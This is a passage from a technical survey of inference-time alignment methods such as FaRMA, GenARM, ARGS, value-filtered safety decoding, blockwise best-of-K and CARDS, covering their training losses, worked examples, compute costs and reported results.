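Their replacement, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), trains a scorer V towards the best-completion target, V_best, with two alternating losses. The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs. The second takes prefixes from the preferred responses and minimizes

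Loss = ½ · (V(prefix) − max over z of V(prefix with z added))²

Both losses are needed because the pair loss alone leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined, and a scorer that gave every text the same number would satisfy the constraint perfectly. Together, they propagate the reward of a finished response back through its prefixes, one token at a time. The maximum covers the whole vocabulary, so FaRMA uses a network that scores every possible next token in a single pass. A conventional reward model would need a separate pass for each token.

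Taking the maximum also makes training vulnerable to errors. Preference data contain only a few continuations of any prefix, so most of the scores in the maximum are for tokens the model never saw there. If the errors on 50,000 tokens were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest overestimate would be about 2 points. The constraint would copy this error into the score of the prefix, and the next maximum could add another. An error shared by all candidates at a step cancels during decoding, but there's no reason for all of them to be equally wrong. The guarantee that V_best favours prefixes of the best response assumes unlimited data, which would eliminate these errors.

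Rashid and colleagues tested all three scorers on two other base models, with 100 prompts for summaries and 50 for dialogue. Standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.19, except for unguided dialogue, where the error is 0.12.

| Task and base model | Unguided | ARGS | PARGS | FaRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.80 |

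FaRMA's lead over PARGS is clearer for summaries than for dialogue. These results also weaken the case for the inherited label, because PARGS beat ARGS by only 0.10 and 0.22, well within the errors, whereas the first study found a large gain on summaries. The two studies used different base models and reward models, which may affect the size of the benefit.

### Rewards as token log-probabilities

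Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid labelling prefixes at all. They train a second language model, π_r, and define the reward of a response as its log-probability under that model:

r(x, y) = sum over the tokens z of y of log π_r(z | prefix before z)

Each token thus has its own score, and the scores add up to the reward of the whole response. Training uses complete pairs only:

Loss = −E[log σ(b · r(x, y_w) − b · r(x, y_l))]

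where b is a constant that sets the scale. This is the DPO loss without the division by the base model's probabilities, so training doesn't involve the model that π_r will later steer. Every log-probability is negative or zero, which means that longer responses tend to start with lower rewards. If an untrained π_r gives tokens an average log-probability of −2, then 50 extra tokens lower the reward by 100, or by 5 points inside the loss when b = 0.05. Training has to overcome this handicap wherever annotators prefer the longer response.

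During decoding, the base model and π_r each supply next-token probabilities, and GenARM combines them:

π(z | prefix) ∝ π_ref(z | prefix) · π_r(z | prefix)^λ

Suppose the base model gives "boring", "short" and "promising" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as before, and π_r gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The guided probabilities are 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19 when λ = 1, and 0.19, 0.32 and 0.49 when λ = 3.

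A sum of log-probabilities may seem too restrictive a form for a reward, but Xu and colleagues prove that it can represent any preference between complete responses. Given an arbitrary reward R, they subtract a constant for each prompt:

r(x, y) = R(x, y) − log(sum over all responses y′ of exp(R(x, y′)))

The result is the logarithm of a probability distribution if the sum is finite, which a limit on response length ensures. Subtracting the same constant from the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the RLHF optimum. Xu and colleagues also prove that the distribution is unique, so the rewards for all complete responses determine every token score, which isn't true of an ordinary reward model. The whole reward can't fall on the last token, because the scorer's probabilities must sum to 1 at every step. But real preference data cover only a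 tiny fraction of responses, so the scores still depend on how π_r generalizes.

The proof covers complete responses, but sampling token by token from the guided distribution can give a different result. Consider a case with ten possible responses that have equal rewards, nine beginning with token A and one with token B. π_r must give each response a probability of 0.1, so it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. If the base model chooses each token half the time, the guided model with λ = 1 chooses A 90% of the time. Applying the same weights to complete responses would leave the two tokens equally likely. The error again comes from normalizing at every step. In its exact form, the GenARM score resembles a soft value that counts all possible endings equally, whereas the RLHF optimum weights them by the base model's probabilities.

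### GenARM's comparison with ARGS

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM, which uses their reward form, with ARGS on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. Both methods steered the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, using reward models of about 7 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response in 65.3% of cases and ARGS's in 26.4%, and called 8.2% ties. Counting each tie as half a win, GenARM scored 69.4%, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points. Its reward model took only 4% longer to train than a conventional one under the same conditions.

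The difference is too large to be chance, but the reward form may not explain all of it. In this test, π_r started as a copy of the base model, and λ was 1. Before any preference training, multiplying the two distributions would have squared the base model's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Some of GenARM's advantage could therefore come from avoiding unlikely tokens. A comparison with an untrained copy in place of π_r would measure this effect. GenARM also used a larger guidance weight. With b = 0.05, its λ of 1 corresponds to a weight of 20 on the ordinary Bradley-Terry scale, against 1.5 for ARGS.

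Xu and colleagues found that ARGS produced gibberish in longer responses when λ = 1.5, so they reduced the weight to 0.4. They attribute the gibberish to inaccurate scoring of partial responses. Another possible reason is that ARGS uses an ordinary reward model, which has no safeguard against nonsensical tokens, whereas π_r is a language model and gives them low probabilities.

Xu and colleagues also looked at token scores after training a version of π_r on harmlessness preferences. For a question about dealing with people who disagree, π_r gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in one response and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in another. A useful token score should do this, but one pair of responses can't show how reliably π_r does it.

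### An implicit value from two models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, obtain a token score from a small language model before and after preference tuning. They tune the model with DPO and compare the probabilities that the two versions assign:

implicit score of z = log π_tuned(z | prefix) − log π_untuned(z | prefix)

This difference can serve as a value function because of how the RLHF optimum factors. If π_tuned were the exact optimum for π_untuned, the score would equal λ times the change in soft value from adding z, where λ is the weight used in tuning. The scores summed from the start of the response would then equal λ times the change in soft value from the prompt to the prefix.

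Dividing by the untuned model's probabilities also removes the problem in the ten-response example. With equal rewards, tuning would leave the model unchanged, every implicit score would be zero, and guidance would have no effect. However, the scores are soft values for the small untuned model's completions, and the steered model may finish the same prefix differently. If the steered model is the untuned model, adding the score with a weight of 1 just reproduces the tuned model.

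Liu and colleagues compared this implicit score with an explicit value function trained by regression, as in CD-FUDGE. Both scorers were GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, and they steered larger versions of GPT-2. The same known reward model generated the preference labels and graded the final text, so the scorers were evaluated on the reward they were meant to learn. The table gives mean rewards for guidance applied token by token.

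| Task and steered model | Unguided | Implicit score | Explicit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 Medium | 1.80 | 4.48 | 2.73 |
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 Large | 1.98 | 4.69 | 2.91 |
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 XL | 1.67 | 4.47 | 2.57 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Medium | −2.67 | −2.63 | −2.63 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −1.86 | −1.47 | −1.78 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 XL | −0.89 | −0.60 | −0.84 |

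The implicit score worked much better than the explicit value function for sentiment, but neither helped much with summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on a single word, such as "like" instead of "dislike", whereas a good summary depends on wider context. The explicit value function was better at ranking whole blocks of text, on both tasks and for all three steered models. The scorers may differ because DPO trains the differences between next tokens directly, while regression trains an overall estimate of the reward, in which those differences are small. Summing the implicit score over a block also adds up its errors.

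The implicit score alone improved responses to general instructions only slightly. Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat with the tuned and untuned versions of Tulu 2 7B, an openly available model. The length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred its responses to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 10.0% to 10.1%. With a pair of models that they had tuned themselves, the rate reached 11.5%.

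## Applying the score token by token, and what it costs

A scorer adds computation to every token it guides, however it was trained. The amount depends mainly on how many candidates it scores and how large it is relative to the base model, but also on how much earlier computation it can reuse.

### One decoding step

Suppose the response so far is "Your story is", and the decoder considers three candidates at each step. A running system then does the following:

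1. The base model reads the newest token, "is". It doesn't reread the earlier text, because a cache holds the intermediate results that its attention layers need. It outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The decoder keeps the k most probable tokens as the candidate set, here "boring", "short" and "promising". Every other token gets a probability of zero at this step.
3. The scorer reads each candidate after the prefix and returns a score for each one. It can process all the candidates in one batch.
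4. The decoder combines the scores with the base log-probabilities, as in the guidance template, and picks a token. Suppose it picks "promising".
5. The scorer's cache keeps its results for "promising" and discards those for the other two candidates. The base model adds "promising" to its own cache when it reads that token at the start of the next step.

The scorer can't start until the base model has proposed candidates, and the base model can't continue until the decoder has chosen one. The two models' running times therefore add up, even if each has its own chip.

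The base model rates the whole vocabulary in one pass because it predicts a token it hasn't yet seen. An ordinary scorer has a single output, which rates the text it has just read, so it must read ten texts to compare ten candidates. Khanov and colleagues express the time for one step with a prefix of t tokens as

T(t) = T_base(t) + k · T_scorer(t + 1)

### Reusing the scorer's earlier work

Deng and Raffel designed reward-augmented decoding so that each scorer evaluation takes little computation. Their scorer processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding "promising" to "Your story is" doesn't change what the scorer has already computed for the first three words, so it can reuse those results and process only one new token per candidate. A scorer that processes text in both directions has to reprocess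 the whole text for each candidate, because a new last word changes the representation of every earlier word.

For a 100-token prompt, a 128-token response and ten candidates per step, a scorer that rereads the prompt and the response so far for every candidate processes about 211,000 tokens. A left-to-right scorer with a cache processes 1,380, because it reads the prompt once and then only the ten candidate tokens at each of the 128 steps.

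Reward-augmented decoding otherwise follows the guidance template, with a scorer trained by squared error on prefixes. Deng and Raffel estimate that it adds about 3% more computation for LLaMA 65B. The increase is small because their scorer, GPT-2 Small, has only about 85 million parameters outside its embedding tables. Scoring twenty candidates would take about as much computation as one pass through a 1.7-billion-parameter model, or 2.6% of a pass through LLaMA 65B. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, scoring twenty candidates would add 240%.

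ARGS can reuse computation in the same way if its reward model processes text from left to right. Khanov and colleagues conclude that its total computation grows with the square of the text length, as in ordinary decoding, but with an extra factor of k. That factor fits their main experiment, where the reward model was as large as the base model, LLaMA-7B, so scoring ten candidates added the equivalent of about ten base-model passes per token.

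### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

A scorer can also have one output for every token in the vocabulary, like a language model. It scores all possible next tokens in a single pass over the prefix, so the computation it needs no longer depends on k. FaRMA and GenARM both use this format. The scorer doesn't need the candidates as input, so it can run at the same time as the base model if the hardware allows.

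The disadvantage of a whole-vocabulary scorer is that it scores tokens without taking them as input. A one-candidate scorer passes "promising" through all its layers together with the prefix, while a whole-vocabulary scorer computes the word's score from the prefix and a single set of output weights for that word. Training may also be harder, because a sampled response shows the result of only one next token at each position, so most of the outputs there receive no direct target.

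Zhou and colleagues compared the two formats in their work on Q♯. After one round of training, the whole-vocabulary format reached 81.4% on held-out GSM8K problems and 66.4% on held-out MATH, compared with the 82.3% and 67.4% given earlier for the one-candidate format. The one-candidate format scored higher on both, but the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

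Even if the loss of one point is real, the reduction in computation may justify it. When a 1-billion-parameter scorer guides an 8-billion-parameter model, evaluating ten candidates separately adds about 1.25 times the base model's computation. Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass adds about an eighth of the base model's computation, plus the computation for a larger output layer.

### Counting the operations

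Rashid and colleagues estimate how much compute PARGS uses from the models' sizes. They approximate the number of parameters outside the embedding tables as 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the vector that represents each token. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter.

Their scorer for summaries and dialogue, DeBERTa-v3-large, has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, which gives 0.30 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 6.44 billion. Ten scorer evaluations therefore take 10 × 0.30 / 6.44, or 0.47, times the compute of a pass through Llama 2 7B as the base model. GPT-2 Large has 0.71 billion parameters by the same formula, so with it as the base model, the same ten evaluations take 4.3 times the compute of a pass.

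| Method | Base model | Scorer | Extra computation per token, in base-model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-augmented decoding | LLaMA 65B | GPT-2 Small | 0.03 |
| PARGS, 10 candidates | Llama 2 7B | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.47 |
| PARGS, 10 candidates | GPT-2 Large | DeBERTa-v3-large | 4.3 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | LLaMA-7B | Same size as base model | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | Any | Not counted | 9 |

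The figure for best-of-10 counts only the generation of the nine additional responses. The reward model must also score all ten, which takes ten evaluations per token position, the same number as PARGS. Including these evaluations raises the extra computation for best-of-10 to 9.5 passes with Llama 2 7B and 13.3 with GPT-2 Large. When the number of candidates per token equals the number of responses, token-level guidance therefore reduces base-model computation but not scorer computation.

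However, the PARGS figures are calculated as if the scorer processes only one new token per candidate. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so it can't reuse its earlier computation exactly. If the prompt and response so far contain 200 tokens, reprocessing them for each candidate multiplies the scorer's computation by 200, and the extra computation with Llama 2 7B rises from 0.47 passes to about 94. Best-of-10 avoids this problem because its scorer processes each response only once, when it is complete. The low figure that Rashid and colleagues calculate therefore applies to a left-to-right scorer of the same size, but probably not to the one they used.

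### Operation counts and waiting time

The number of operations is only a rough guide to how long a user waits. Khanov and colleagues timed ARGS with OPT-2.7B as the base model and ten candidates. They report that generation time "increases only by 1.9 times" over greedy decoding, which most likely means a response took 1.9 times as long. By the parameter formula, ARGS would need 2.2 times as many operations as greedy decoding with their 350-million-parameter scorer, or 1.3 times as many with their 125-million-parameter one.

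Batching makes guidance faster than you would expect from the number of scorer calls. To generate one token for one user, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Ten candidates in a batch can share one fetch of the scorer's weights, so scoring them takes little longer than scoring one. Khanov and colleagues suggest scoring candidates in parallel to reduce the delay further, so their timing probably doesn't include the full benefit.

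A small scorer takes longer to run than its size suggests because its layers must run one after another. OPT-350M has about an eighth as many parameters as OPT-2.7B but three-quarters as many layers (24 versus 32). Moving data between the two models also slows guidance. On a server that handles many users at once, arithmetic takes up more of the total time, so the operation count predicts running time better.

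Best-of-10 benefits even more from batching. Its ten responses don't depend on one another, so a chip with enough memory can generate them in parallel, taking much less than ten times as long as for one response. Guidance has to wait for the scorer at every token. A user may therefore wait longer for a guided response than for best-of-10, even if guidance needs only a seventh of the operations, as the idealized count for Llama 2 7B implies.

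### Guiding only where the base model is uncertain

A decoder can also skip the scorer at steps where the base model strongly prefers one token. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, then with λ = 1 the second token's score must be 4.6 points higher than the first's to make the two equally likely. An accurate scorer will rarely change the choice at such a step, but a noisy one may replace an obviously correct word ending.

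Hu and colleagues use this idea in sparse junction steering, which they introduced in February 2026. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution:

H = −sum over z of π_ref(z | prefix) · log π_ref(z | prefix)

If H exceeds a threshold, the decoder applies the guidance template. Otherwise it samples from the base model. This check adds almost no computation because the base model's forward pass already produces the probabilities.

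Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other ways of choosing which steps to guide, on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The alternatives were random steps, the first tokens of the response, sudden rises in entropy, and steps where the model's attention reached further back in the text. Entropy gave the highest rewards for nearly every share of steps guided. On harmful requests, guiding only the first tokens worked about as well when the share was small, since the start of a response often determines whether the model refuses. It did worse on general instructions, where the uncertain steps were spread more evenly.

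The best results usually came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, with an entropy threshold of around 1.0. These percentages count the steps at which the scorer ran, whether or not it changed the sampled token. Harmful requests produced more uncertainty, so the same threshold triggered guidance more often on them. The comparison with guiding every token is slightly biased towards selective guidance, because Hu and colleagues could pick the best of several thresholds, while guiding every token has only one setting.

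They also compared selective guidance with guiding every token, grading the responses with the reward model from their comparison of training losses and with GPT-4o, which rated 100 responses per test on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Base model and test | Reward: unguided | Reward: every token | Reward: selected tokens | GPT-4o: every token | GPT-4o: selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
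| Qwen3 4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

On harmful requests, selective guidance kept at least 96% of the reward gain from guiding every token. On instructions, it raised the reward more than guiding every token did for both Qwen3 models but not for Llama, and evaluation with GPT-4o showed a clear difference only for Qwen3 4B. These results are stronger evidence that many scorer calls are unnecessary than that skipping them improves the text.

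With ten candidates and a scorer as large as the base model, guiding every token adds ten base-model passes per token. Hu and colleagues count an average of two added passes per token when the decoder guides a fifth of the tokens. A scorer with a cache must also process the tokens from the skipped steps before its next evaluation, which raises the average to 2.8, although it can process several of them together.

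They found that guiding about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8, and they estimate that it needs a quarter of the computation. A fuller count supports that estimate: selective guidance takes about 3.8 passes per token, including the base model's own, while best-of-8 takes 16 if the scorer is as large as the base model and reads every response.

A timing test on an H200 chip compared best-of-n with and without selective guidance at similar quality. Guidance made sampling 5.5 to 18.9 times faster but roughly doubled memory use, because the chip also had to hold the scorer. The test used a batch size of 1, which would exaggerate the speedup if best-of-n had to generate its responses one at a time.

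A basic weakness of entropy as a signal is that it measures the base model's uncertainty, not the importance of the choice. After "Your story is", the probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.90. With a threshold of 1.0, the decoder would skip the scorer and write "boring" 60% of the time, even though the scorer gives "promising" a much higher score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can greatly affect the rest of the response.

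Uncertainty can also trigger token replacement. Hu and colleagues describe Nudging, a 2025 method by Fei, Razeghi and Singh in which a small aligned model replaces tokens where the larger base model is uncertain. Guidance, by contrast, only reweights the base model's own candidates. Hu and colleagues left Nudging out of their experiments because they could not fairly match its quality and training requirements with those of a scorer.

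### Changing only low-valued tokens

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) runs the scorer at every step but changes the base model's choice only when it looks unsafe. The scorer estimates the probability that the base model's finished response will be safe. The decoder draws K tokens from the base model's distribution and accepts the first whose estimate is at least a threshold c. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

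Suppose the scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for "boring", "short" and "promising" are such probabilities, and c = 0.3. The filter removes "boring" and rescales the base probabilities of the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. It doesn't favour "promising" over "short", because both are above the threshold. With c = 0.05, all three tokens pass and the base probabilities don't change. Among all distributions that exclude tokens below the threshold, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If the values are exact, filtering also never lowers the expected safety of the finished response.

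The threshold limits how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe responses that ever fall below c is at most

(c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the bound is 4.8%. It is small because more than 70% of the completions of any prefix with a value below 0.3 are unsafe, so few safe responses pass through such a prefix.

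This bound requires exact values. For a learned scorer, Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold c on a separate set of safe responses from the base model. They record the lowest estimate along each response, then set c so that only a chosen share, α, of these minimums fall below it. If new safe responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the filter alters at most a share α of them on average, even if the scorer is poor. A poor scorer forces a lower threshold, so the filter blocks fewer unsafe responses. The guarantee doesn't limit how many tokens change within an altered response.

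The scorer is a small three-layer network that takes the base model's internal state as input. Evaluating it requires little computation, but the base model must first process each candidate to produce that state. The pass for the accepted token can also serve as the next step's base-model pass, so a decoder that tests candidates one at a time does little extra work when the first one qualifies. Drawing and testing K candidates in a batch avoids delays after a rejection but requires more computation. Einbinder and colleagues report that their method is comparable in computational efficiency to the other guidance methods they tested.

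In one test, they compared the filter with controlled decoding. Both methods used the same scorer, and λ was 0.2.

| Prompts | Limit on altered safe responses (α) | Harmless, unguided | Harmless, value filter | Harmless, controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% |

The filter made responses safer, but its settings allowed it to alter between 45% and 85% of responses that were already safe. The comparison also disadvantages controlled decoding. The values lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 0.2 the method raises the probability of a certainly safe token relative to a certainly unsafe one by a factor of only 1.22. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to give similar average values under the scorer, not similar amounts of change to the text.

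They also added random noise to the scorer's estimates. Across the three datasets and five noise levels, including no noise, the filter produced a higher share of harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas in controlled decoding any error that differs between candidates changes their relative weights. The filter is more sensitive to errors when many candidates have values close to the threshold.

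A broader comparison used 500 prompts per dataset and varied each method's settings, with λ as high as 10 for controlled decoding. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses stayed closer to the base model's than those of controlled decoding or ARGS, and they were about as helpful or slightly more so. When the base model's response was already safe, the other methods tended to make it less safe and less helpful, while the filter did little damage. The same Llama 3.1 8B model labelled the scorer's training data and judged the final responses, so some of the measured safety gain may reflect that model's errors.

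## Choosing among short blocks of text

With token-by-token guidance, decoding pauses for the scorer at every token, and the scorer compares candidates that differ in a single word. Having the base model generate a short block of text before the scorer scores it reduces both problems. Mudgal and colleagues proposed this variant, blockwise best-of-K, alongside their token-level method.

### Blockwise best-of-K

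The decoder repeats three steps:

1. The base model samples K separate continuations of the prefix, each M tokens long.
2. The prefix scorer reads each continuation after the prefix and returns one score.
3. The decoder appends the block with the highest score and discards the rest.

Suppose the decoder samples K = 3 blocks of M = 4 tokens at each step, and each word is one token. After "Your story is", the base model might write "boring and too long", "short but well paced" and "promising but needs editing", which receive scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. The decoder keeps the third block and samples three continuations of the longer text. It stops when it picks a block that contains the end token.

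The base model samples each block without guidance, so it alone determines word endings and grammar within the block. The decoder can choose a block only if it appears among the K samples, so it can't make any block more than K times as likely as it is under the base model. Token-level guidance has no such limit. With λ = 5, for example, a score gap of 2 between two tokens changes their odds by a factor of 22,000. Repeated block choices can still lead to unusual text, because the limit grows by a factor of K with each block. With K = 6, a response of four blocks can be up to 1,296 times as likely as it is under the base model.

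K replaces λ as the control on guidance strength. Only the ranking of the blocks matters, so scaling up the scorer's outputs doesn't strengthen the guidance. Blockwise choice also tolerates random noise in the scores. If the scorer returned fresh random numbers, the decoder would pick one of the K blocks at random, which is equivalent to sampling from the base model. In the guidance template, the same random numbers would make unlikely tokens more common. Systematic errors, such as a preference for flattery, affect both methods.

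### From one token to a complete response

With M = 1, the method becomes a form of token-level guidance. In the running example, the base model gives "boring", "short" and "promising" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the scorer ranks them in the opposite order. With K = 4, the decoder picks "promising" whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. It picks "short" with probability 0.53 and "boring" with probability 0.13. The guidance template also gives "promising" a probability of 0.34 when λ is about 2.7, but it gives "boring" 0.31 instead of 0.13.

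If M is at least as long as the response, the decoder makes only one choice, among K complete responses. This is best-of-n if the prefix scorer ranks complete responses in the same order as the reward model. For block sizes in between, a larger M means fewer choices but more text for the scorer to evaluate before each one.

### Bounds on the KL divergence

The bound for best-of-n comes from the rank of the chosen response. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-K returns that response only if the other K − 1 samples all score lower, so it multiplies the response's probability by K · u^(K−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the returned responses is

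log K − (K − 1)/K

This is the exact KL divergence if no two samples ever tie. Ties, including repeated samples of the same text, can only make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound in general.

Blockwise choice applies the same selection to each block, and the divergences of successive blocks add up. Mudgal and colleagues therefore use the bound

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) × (average number of blocks per response)

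where the number of blocks is the response's length divided by M, rounded up. For K = 6, each block contributes at most 0.96. A response of 128 tokens has four blocks of 32, which gives a total of 3.8.

| Method, 128-token response | KL bound | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 0.96 | 768 |
| Blockwise, K = 6, M = 32 | 3.8 | 768 |
| Best-of-50 | 2.9 | 6,400 |
| Best-of-125 | 3.8 | 16,000 |

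The bounds guarantee that blockwise choice diverges by at most 3.8 and best-of-50 by at most 2.9. They can't show that blockwise choice diverges more, since true values of 2.5 for blockwise choice and 2.8 for best-of-50 would satisfy both bounds.

The gap between the true divergence and the bound depends mostly on how predictable the text is. In the example with M = 1 and K = 4, the true divergence is 0.52 and the bound is 0.64. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the scorer prefers the alternative, choosing the best of six samples gives a divergence of 0.06, while the bound is 0.96. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly predictable, so the bound of 123 for a 128-token response with M = 1 and K = 6 is probably far too high. Two samples of a 32-token block are rarely identical, so the bound of 3.8 for M = 32 should be much closer to the true divergence, unless the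 scorer often gives equal scores.

### The length experiment

A simple model suggests why six candidates per block could match fifty complete responses. Suppose the final reward is the sum of four independent contributions, one per block, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer measures them perfectly. The best of six draws is on average 1.27 above the mean, so four choices add 5.1 to the reward. A complete response's reward has a standard deviation of 2, so the best of 50 adds 4.5. Best-of-125 has the same KL bound as the blockwise method and adds 5.2, but it generates about twenty times as many tokens.

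Mudgal and colleagues found a similar saving when they rewarded long replies to Reddit conversations. Both the base model and the scorer came from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, and the reward was the logarithm of the reply's length. Blockwise choice with K = 6 and the CD-Q scorer produced replies of very similar length to those from best-of-50, with a very similar KL bound. Each block adds 0.96 to the bound, so equal bounds would mean about three blocks per reply.

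Length is a convenient reward for such a test because it can be measured exactly, but it also makes blockwise choice easy. A block that ends the reply is usually worse than one that continues it, and the scorer can detect the difference immediately. Blockwise choice did not match best-of-n when the goal was helpful and harmless dialogue or a good summary. Best-of-n selects with the reward model itself, while blockwise choice uses a learned scorer, which was less accurate than the reward model in the earlier check on complete dialogue responses.

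Blockwise choice also shortens the wait for the first words, regardless of the reward. Best-of-n must complete all K responses before showing the user anything, while a blockwise decoder can display the first block after generating and scoring M tokens per candidate. For a 1,000-token essay with M = 32, the first words appear about thirty times sooner. However, the decoder can't withdraw displayed text if every continuation turns out badly.

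### How long a block should be

In another experiment, Mudgal and colleagues varied the block length M while steering dialogue towards helpful and harmless replies. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate against the base model at the same KL divergence. They tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens because they expected longer blocks to lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-n.

Scorer noise is a plausible explanation. If final rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and responses have 256 tokens, one token typically changes the expected reward by about 0.13, as calculated earlier. Changes over successive tokens partly cancel, so a block of 32 tokens changes the expected reward by about 0.7. A scorer with a random error of 0.5 can often pick the better of two such blocks, but it does little better than chance on single tokens.

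They also plotted the upper bound on divergence, which favoured long blocks because the bound overstates the true divergence most when blocks are short and predictable. Some of the apparent disadvantage of small blocks may therefore come from using this bound as the horizontal axis. Measuring the divergence directly would show whether it does.

### Accepting or rejecting a segment

Blockwise best-of-K draws K samples for every block, even when the first is good. Cascade reward sampling (CARDS; Li et al., 2024) instead samples one candidate segment at a time and moves on as soon as one is good enough. It also differs from blockwise best-of-K in where a segment ends and how the decoder judges it.

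A segment ends when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution reaches a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 3.0 for LLaMA-7B and 2.0 for Mistral 7B. They recommend adjusting the threshold until a response has five to ten segments, and they cut off very long segments, for example at 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model then scores the prompt and the response up to that point. Li and colleagues argue that these scores are reliable at segment boundaries, but the evidence on whether the scores predict final rewards is mixed.

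The decoder accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp(λ · (r − threshold)))

and otherwise discards it and samples another from the same prefix. The threshold rises in a straight line from a starting value to a target reward r*. The starting value is halfway between the reward model's score for the bare prompt and r*. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, r* was 8.5, λ was 1.43 and responses could have up to 128 tokens. If the prompt scores 2.5, the threshold starts at 5.5 and reaches 6.25 after 32 tokens. A segment that brings the score to 6.5 always passes, while one that brings it to 5.25 passes 24% of the time.

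Exact rejection sampling would need a threshold at least as high as the best score any segment could get. Accepted segments would then follow the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(λ · r). CARDS uses a lower threshold to save time, so it treats all segments above the threshold alike. The published algorithm also sets no limit on the number of attempts. If every segment scored three points below the threshold, the decoder would need about 73 attempts on average to accept one.

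The next table compares CARDS with best-of-20 and ARGS on computation and quality. ARGS scored 40 candidates per token here. Passes are per response, and times are for 100 responses. The reward comes from the model that guided or selected the text.

| Base model and method | Base-model passes | Reward-model passes | Minutes | Reward | GPT-4, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
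| LLaMA-7B, ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 7.85 | 5.82 |
| LLaMA-7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 8.30 | 6.28 |
| Mistral 7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 236.7 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| Mistral 7B, ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 244.3 | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| Mistral 7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48.4 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

CARDS was about three to five times as fast as either alternative and scored higher on both measures. But the comparison favored CARDS in two ways. First, best-of-20 and CARDS both took about 0.05 seconds per pass, which suggests that best-of-20 generated its responses one after another, when it could have generated them in parallel. Second, ARGS would have needed only a quarter as many reward-model passes if it had used ten candidates, as Khanov and colleagues did. On Mistral 7B, CARDS beat best-of-20 by 4.9 points of reward but only 0.2 points in GPT-4's rating. Much of the extra reward may therefore reflect quirks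 of the reward model.

CARDS loses some of its advantage when a server handles several requests together, because the requests' segments end at different times. Li and colleagues tried ending all segments in a batch when their average entropy reached the threshold. With this rule, increasing the batch size from one request to four on Mistral 7B lowered the reward from 12.17 to 9.74 and raised the number of base-model passes from 568 to 927.

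CARDS remains a common baseline in 2026, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. When Einbinder and colleagues compared it with the value filter, CARDS often altered responses that were already safe. A rule that rejects segments below a rising target will alter an acceptable response whenever it scores lower than the target.

### Segments of fixed length

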